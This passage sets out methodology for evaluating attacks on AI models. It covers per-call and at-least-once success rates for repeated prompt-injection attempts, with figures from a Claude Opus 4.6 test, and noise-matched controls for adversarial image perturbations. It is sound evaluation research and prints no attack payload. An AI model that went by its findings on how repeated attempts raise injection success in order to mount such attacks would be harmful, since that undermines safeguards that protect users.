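If calls were independent, an attack that works on 5% of them would succeed at least once in ten calls 40% of the time. Real attempts are often not independent. In the prompt-injection test on Claude Opus 4.6, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. With independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would have passed 98% after 20 attempts, but it was 78.6% after 200. The attack evidently failed every time in some cases, so a test should report both the success rate per call and the share of images that succeeded at least once.

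Every test also needs a random-noise control. The noise should have the same per-pixel budget and Euclidean size as the perturbation, because Mao and colleagues found that size alone can have a large effect. If an attack changes 40% of a service's answers and matching noise changes 35%, the optimised pattern accounts for only about five percentage points. For a targeted attack, a perturbation made for a different target is a useful second control, because it shows how often the judge records a match by chance.

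Researchers should define success before they see the responses, treat refusals as a separate outcome, and keep the full text of every response. Others can then rescore the responses by a stricter measure, even after the provider has withdrawn the model.
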